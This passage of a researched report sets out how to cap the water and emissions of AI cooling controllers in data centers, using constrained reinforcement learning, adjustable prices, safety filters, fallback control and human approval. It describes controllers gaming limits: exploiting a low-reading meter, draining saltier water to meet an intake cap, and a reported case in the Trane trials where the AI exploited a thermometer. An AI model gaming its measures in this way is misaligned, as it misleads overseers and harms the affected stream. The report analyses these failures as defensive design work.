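An assessment of a data center also leaves out what the center's customers do with the computing. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, argue that these uses could matter more than AI's own footprint. AI could help power grids run on clean energy, but companies could also use it to extract more oil or to sell more goods through targeted advertising. Greater efficiency could also increase consumption through rebound effects.

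Gaffney and colleagues define Earth alignment as developing and using AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". Strong alignment has three criteria. AI should help make production and consumption sustainable, or at least not obstruct this. Access to AI tools should be fair and should not concentrate power. AI should also support social cohesion and reliable information, because societies need trust to make long-term decisions. Systems can meet these criteria to different degrees. They want governments to require environmental reporting and to consider classifying AI that foreseeably threatens the Earth system as high or unacceptable risk.

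The principle covers effects that a site assessment and a cooling controller's penalty both miss, but it sets no numerical limit. For example, data centers "must avoid excessive water consumption in water-stressed regions", but the paper doesn't define "excessive". It also provides no way to score a system that cuts emissions while concentrating power.

Gaffney and colleagues make one demand that is easier to test. They write that expanding AI must not compromise an absolute reduction in the carbon and ecological footprints of its operations, so total emissions should fall even as computing grows. The IEA instead projects that data center emissions will double by 2035.

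Gaffney called for AI business models that fit "a goal of halving emissions every decade" in the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney's new article calls for "Earth Alignment"* (2025). Halving emissions in a decade requires a cut of about 6.7% a year. Applied to data centers, the goal would limit emissions to about 88 million tonnes in ten years, down from 175 million tonnes now.

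Turning this into a limit for one site requires a rule for sharing the total. If each site had to halve its own emissions, a 100-megawatt data center running on gas-fired power would have to cut its emissions from about 350,000 tonnes a year to 175,000 over the decade. A new data center has no past emissions to halve, so it would get no allowance under this rule. Sharing the total in proportion to the computing each site does would favor new sites and penalize old, inefficient ones, and the principle does not determine which rule is fairer.

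Even an agreed global total would be little help for water, because the limit has to be set for each stream. In the example of the ten plants, it comes from the 60 liters a second that the fish need.

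## A worked design for limiting a cooling controller

After an authority decides how much water a stream can spare, engineers must keep the controller within that amount. A penalty may not be enough, because a large enough energy saving can outweigh it. A cap rules out exceeding the limit, however much energy that would save.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains controllers to respect limits, usually write the task as a constrained decision problem. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, give a version that simplifies to:

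maximize E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ · Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ εᵢ for every cost i

R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, such as a low energy bill. Each Cᵢ is an environmental side effect, such as cubic meters of water evaporated, and εᵢ is its cap. E is the average over everything the controller can't predict, and γ is the discount factor. Designers have to choose every cap, but they don't have to decide how much carbon a liter of water is worth.

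A weekly cap on water use should have no discount. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 15-minute step, water used at the end of the week counts about a thousandth as much as water used at the start. The cap also applies only to the average, so a controller can satisfy it and still use too much in hot weeks. Su and colleagues describe a stricter form in which the total must stay under the cap with a chosen probability. A probability of 95% would still allow the controller to exceed the cap in two or three weeks a year. An instantaneous constraint is stricter still because it applies at every step.

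### A weekly cap for the 10-megawatt plant

Without a limit, the 10-megawatt plant from the drought example evaporates 18 cubic meters of water an hour, or about 3,020 a week. Suppose the water authority sets a cap of 2,000 cubic meters a week. To stay within it, the plant needs about 57 hours of dry cooling a week, which uses 85 megawatt-hours more electricity. After subtracting the savings on water, this costs about $3,600 a week, or $3.50 for each cubic meter saved.

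At an assumed marginal rate of 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity emits 34 tonnes. Emissions would be 79 tonnes if coal stations supplied it, and close to zero if it came from wind power that would otherwise go to waste.

### Prices, penalties and filters

A common way to enforce a cap is to charge the controller a price that rises while it uses too much. The controller pays λ dollars per cubic meter on top of the water bill, and the software updates λ after each period:

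new λ = max(0, λ + η · (W − c))

W is the water used in the period, c is the period's share of the cap, and η sets how fast the price moves. The plant's share is 286 cubic meters a day, and a day of full evaporation uses 432. Dry cooling becomes cheaper when λ exceeds $3.50. If the price starts at zero and η is 0.01, the first week goes as follows:

| Day | λ | Cooling | Water used |
|---|---|---|---|
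| 1 | $0 | Evaporative | 432 m³ |
| 2 | $1.46 | Evaporative | 432 m³ |
| 3 | $2.93 | Evaporative | 432 m³ |
| 4 | $4.39 | Dry | 0 |
| 5 | $1.53 | Evaporative | 432 m³ |
| 6 | $2.99 | Evaporative | 432 m³ |
| 7 | $4.46 | Dry | 0 |

The plant uses 2,160 cubic meters, 8% over the cap. If the rule keeps running, the weekly average approaches 2,000 cubic meters, and the accumulated excess never goes much above 500. Raising the price more slowly is riskier. With η at 0.001, λ would take 24 days to reach $3.50, and by then the plant would be about 3,500 cubic meters over the cap.

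No fixed penalty could produce this result in the example, because the plant evaporates water all week if the penalty is below $3.50 and never does if it is above. In a real plant, the cost of dry cooling varies with the weather, so some fixed penalty would keep water use to about 2,000 cubic meters in a typical week, but a heatwave would push use over the cap. *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns cost and carbon limits for AI agents, reports that a penalty tuned to meet a budget on average still allows breaches most of the time. Penalties are also hard to choose, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific values for the Trane trials. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020), fixed weights could lead a controller to minimize only energy use or only violations of temperature and humidity limits, so the researchers also designed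 a version with adjustable weights.

A filter checks each action before the plant carries it out and blocks or changes any that would break a limit. With a weekly cap, it would allow evaporation until the 2,000 cubic meters ran out. A controller that minimized cost without planning ahead would start evaporating water at midnight on Monday morning, run out at about 3 p.m. on Friday, and use dry cooling all weekend, however hot it was. The filter keeps the plant under the cap but may let it use the water at the wrong times, while the price spreads use over the week but can overshoot the cap. An engineer could use the price to plan water use and the filter to enforce the cap.

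Su and colleagues classify filters among the methods that can guarantee a limit, and penalties and adjustable prices among those that only encourage it. In practice, a filter is only as good as its predictions. The one in the Trane trials, as Rawat writes it, allows an action if

μ + α · σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ measures how much their predictions differ, α sets how cautious the filter is, and u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 15 cubic meters of water an hour, and the networks predict 14 on average with a σ of 0.6. The filter allows the action if α is 1, because μ + ασ is 14.6, and blocks it if α is 2, because μ + ασ is 15.2.

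Luo and colleagues concluded that they could not guarantee limits on future sensor readings. A cap on withdrawals is easier to guarantee, because an engineer can restrict the intake valve or pump regardless of which software runs the plant. A limit on the river's level would be much harder to guarantee, because the level also depends on rain and on other users.

### Results with thermal limits

Most work on safe control in data centers aims to keep servers from overheating. In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) first trained a controller in simulation with only a fixed penalty for leaving a set temperature range. Over 50 simulated days, the temperature exceeded the 32 °C safety limit in more than 1,000 of the 15-minute steps, over a fifth of the total, and sometimes by more than 15 °C. Lowering the target temperature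 didn't solve the problem.

The controller was then trained to imitate a conventional one and given a filter. Whenever the filter predicts overheating, it substitutes the closest action it predicts to be safe. These changes cut violations by 94.5–99% compared with the penalty alone, and the controller still used 18–26.6% less power than conventional control. The savings may be smaller elsewhere, because the conventional controller in this comparison adjusted only the supply air temperature.

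A well-run data center rarely overheats, so its records may not contain the conditions a filter has to predict. Wang and colleagues found that a neural network trained only on normal operation predicted unsafe temperatures poorly. An equation based on conservation of energy, fitted to the same kind of records, had an average error below 0.9 °C. A designer could similarly model a stream's flow as the flow from upstream minus all withdrawals, but no equation that simple predicts when the stream's mussels will die.

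In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested controllers in a digital twin of a real data center. The best one cut energy use by 4.09% and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C. They calibrated the twin against the real plant's records, but both results come from the twin.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, replayed a year of data from the Frontier supercomputer. They considered only small changes, such as coolant up to 1.5 °C warmer, and excluded any that broke the limits they had set. They estimate that such changes could have recovered up to 96% of the year's excess cooling energy. But they count energy as excess whenever the plant used more than their model predicted. The model's typical error alone would produce roughly the excess they found, so the estimated saving may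 be mostly prediction error.

The most convincing results come from working plants. The Trane trials used a filter, while Zhan and colleagues used a penalty to keep to their temperature limit. A similar penalty failed in the simulation by Wang and colleagues, but Zhan and colleagues' controller learned from past records instead of by overheating servers.

### Results with water and emissions

Researchers have applied caps on water and carbon in scheduling simulations. In *Water-Constrained Geographic Load Balancing in Data Centers*, Islam, Ren and colleagues (2015) simulated a year of operation at four US sites. Their scheduler, WATCH, chooses where to send each job and how many servers to keep on. It keeps a running total of water used beyond the budget and raises the price of water in proportion to that total. This is equivalent to the price rule above.

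WATCH cut the combined water use of the data centers and their power stations by 20% and cost about 3% more than a scheduler that ignored water. A 5% cut raised the cost by less than 1%. The cost includes a charge for slower responses to users. In an extension, the scheduler met caps on water and carbon together. Islam and colleagues had to infer much of their data, and they advise against relying heavily on the exact numbers.

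No published trial appears to have put a water or emissions cap on a learned cooling controller in a working plant. The closest is Meta's pilot, where saving water was a goal but no cap was reported.

### The hottest afternoon

A weekly cap limits how much water the plant takes but not when, which matters because dry cooling is most expensive in the hottest hours. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) cites a company's figures for Central Europe, where PUE peaks at 1.35 with dry cooling and 1.10 with evaporative cooling. At those peaks, dry cooling for 10 megawatts of computing would draw 2.5 megawatts more than evaporative cooling, compared with the average of 1.5 assumed so far. The extra power would cost $150 an hour, and the controller would choose dry cooling only if water cost more than $8.33 per cubic meter.

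A controller that must use dry cooling for 57 hours a week will therefore do so in the coolest hours, about eight each night. It will still evaporate water at the full 5 liters a second on the hottest afternoon, when the stream is likely to be at its lowest, and meet the weekly cap. The same pattern strains the public water systems that Han and colleagues studied.

An hourly cap would limit the afternoon's withdrawal, and a cap linked to the stream's flow would also tighten during a drought. Some water licenses already work this way, requiring users to stop withdrawing when a river falls below a set flow. In the example of ten plants on one stream, the fish need 60 liters a second. If the authority measures the flow above all the plants and divides the rest equally, the caps are:

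| Flow above the plants | Cap for each plant | Share of cooling by evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 liters a second or more | 5 liters a second | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 80% |
| 70 | 1 | 20% |
| 60 or less | 0 | 0% |

If the flow is 70 liters a second on the hottest afternoon, each plant does 80% of its cooling dry, which takes an extra 2 megawatts. Six hours of this add 12 megawatt-hours and, at the assumed marginal emissions rate, about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant without enough dry coolers would have to do less computing.

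A water tank could avoid most of this. Ren and colleagues propose tanks, limits on water supply in each time slot, and cooling that depends on current water stress, but they have not tested the combination. To evaporate at the full rate for six hours, the plant would need 86 cubic meters of water more than its cap allows, which would fit in a cube 4.4 meters on a side. The plant could fill the tank within its cap at night, when dry cooling uses relatively little electricity. In rainy regions, the tank could also store rainwater, which Talukder and colleagues estimate could supply up to 100% of a data center's on-site cooling water.

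### Harm moved to a power station or another site

The 85 megawatt-hours of extra electricity under the weekly cap use about 100 cubic meters of water at gas-fired power stations, or 154 at the US average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour that Talukder and colleagues cite. This offsets 10% to 15% of the water saved at the cooling plant. Gaster (2026), in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, estimates that US data centers use more than ten times as much water indirectly, through electricity generation, as they do directly. By that estimate, a cap on on-site water alone would cover less than a tenth of the total.

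The remedy is to cap emissions and power station water use too, but the caps can conflict. Suppose the plant may emit at most 25 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide a week. That allows only about 42 hours of dry cooling, so the plant would evaporate about 2,270 cubic meters of water and exceed its water cap. To meet both caps, the data center would have to do about 9% less computing.

When a cap covers several sites together, a scheduler can meet it by moving work to a place where water is scarcer. In simulations by Islam and colleagues, a tighter total cap made WATCH send more work to California, which was in a severe drought when they wrote their paper, because the site there used the least water per kilowatt-hour. They also simulated a separate cap for each site, which cut on-site water use by 20% at every site while keeping costs low. Separate caps give the scheduler less flexibility, and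 they can't stop customers from taking their work to another company's site.

### Unmeasured pathways and badly placed sensors

A controller may also meet a cap by increasing something that nobody limits. A cooling tower has to drain some salty water. Islam and colleagues give the amount as the evaporation divided by S − 1, where S is how many times saltier the drained water is than the supply, typically between 3 and 10. If 18 cubic meters evaporate each hour, the plant drains 9 cubic meters an hour when S is 3 and 2 when S is 10. If the cap covered total intake, a controller that could adjust the drain valve could save 7 cubic meters an hour without any dry cooling, but the drained water would be more than three times as salty.

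A separate limit on the water's saltiness would prevent this and needs only a simple sensor in the drain. Limits on fan noise would need microphones, and every added limit leaves the controller fewer choices.

Sensor placement also matters. Wang and colleagues extended their filter to rooms with uneven temperatures, because a server can overheat while the room's average temperature stays safe. A single stream gauge can miss a local problem in a similar way. Suppose the gauge reads 100 liters a second above the ten plants, and a farm downstream of them takes 15. The plants' caps would leave 60 liters a second in the stream, but only 45 would reach the fish below the farm. The remedy is another gauge where the fish live, which costs money to install and maintain.

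Meters can be wrong as well. If the plant's meter reads 10% too low, a cap of 2,000 cubic meters allows about 2,220. A controller could learn to exploit such an error, as the AI in the Trane trials did with a thermometer. The authority could install its own meter, withhold the readings from the controller, and apply the cap to whichever meter's reading is higher. The authority would have to pay for calibration and staff, and the operator would have to give it access.

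### Many controllers reacting at once

Even a well-measured cap can cause swings in stream flow and power demand if every plant responds in the same way. Suppose all ten plants stop evaporating water whenever a gauge below them reads less than 60 liters a second. The stream carries 100, and they take 50, so the gauge reads 50 and they all stop. The flow returns to 100, they all start again, and the cycle repeats. On the hottest afternoon, each switch to dry cooling would also add 25 megawatts of demand within minutes. Ren and colleagues note that peak cooling demand typically coincides with stress on the grid, but they did not test groups of controllers.

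Dividing the water in advance, as in the table of caps, avoids the cycle because no plant's cap depends on what the others are doing. The authority could also limit how fast each plant changes over, or give the plants different switching times, but some would then start dry cooling earlier than necessary and use more electricity. On days when both water and power were short, a grid operator would also need to help set the schedule.

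### Fallback and human approval

If no permitted action remains, the AI needs to hand control to another system, such as the conventional one in the Trane trials. But a fallback designed to protect servers may be bad for a river. In one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared, the fallback supplied the coldest air at the highest flow, which could evaporate a lot of water in a plant with cooling towers. It also took over only after the room had overheated. A plant with a water cap needs a conventional mode that stays within the cap, for example by using only dry cooling and reducing the computing load if the servers get too warm. This mode uses extra electricity and delays work whenever the AI fails.

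Engineers could also keep the AI close to the old controller at all times. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) develops a method that bounds a learned controller's costs relative to those of a trusted policy at every moment, with data center cooling as a motivating example. Such a bound might let the AI use at most 2% more water than the old system would have used by the same point in the week. This would not help if the old system also drained the stream.

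Human approval is practical only for rare decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week, and nobody could review them all carefully. The controller could request approval before any irreversible action, such as draining a storage pond whose clay lining would crack, and leave the pond alone if nobody answered. The operator would have to keep someone on call who knew enough about the stream to judge the request. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, an expert can approve an action, change it or choose a conservative alternative, but their case study doesn't test this step.

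The parts of the design have reached different stages:

| Part of the design | Furthest test |
|---|---|
| Filter on predicted temperatures | Working plants (Luo and colleagues) |
| Return to conventional control | Working plants (Luo and colleagues) |
| Adjustable price that enforces a water or carbon cap | Simulated scheduling (Islam and colleagues) |
| Separate water cap for each site | Simulated scheduling (Islam and colleagues) |
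| Hourly water limits combined with tanks | Proposal (Ren and colleagues) |
| Expert approval of actions | Proposal (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Flow-linked caps on an AI controller, independent meters, staggered switching | Proposal |

A first field test of a water cap could reuse the filter from the Trane trials, with hourly water use as one of the predicted quantities, and check the result against a utility's meter.
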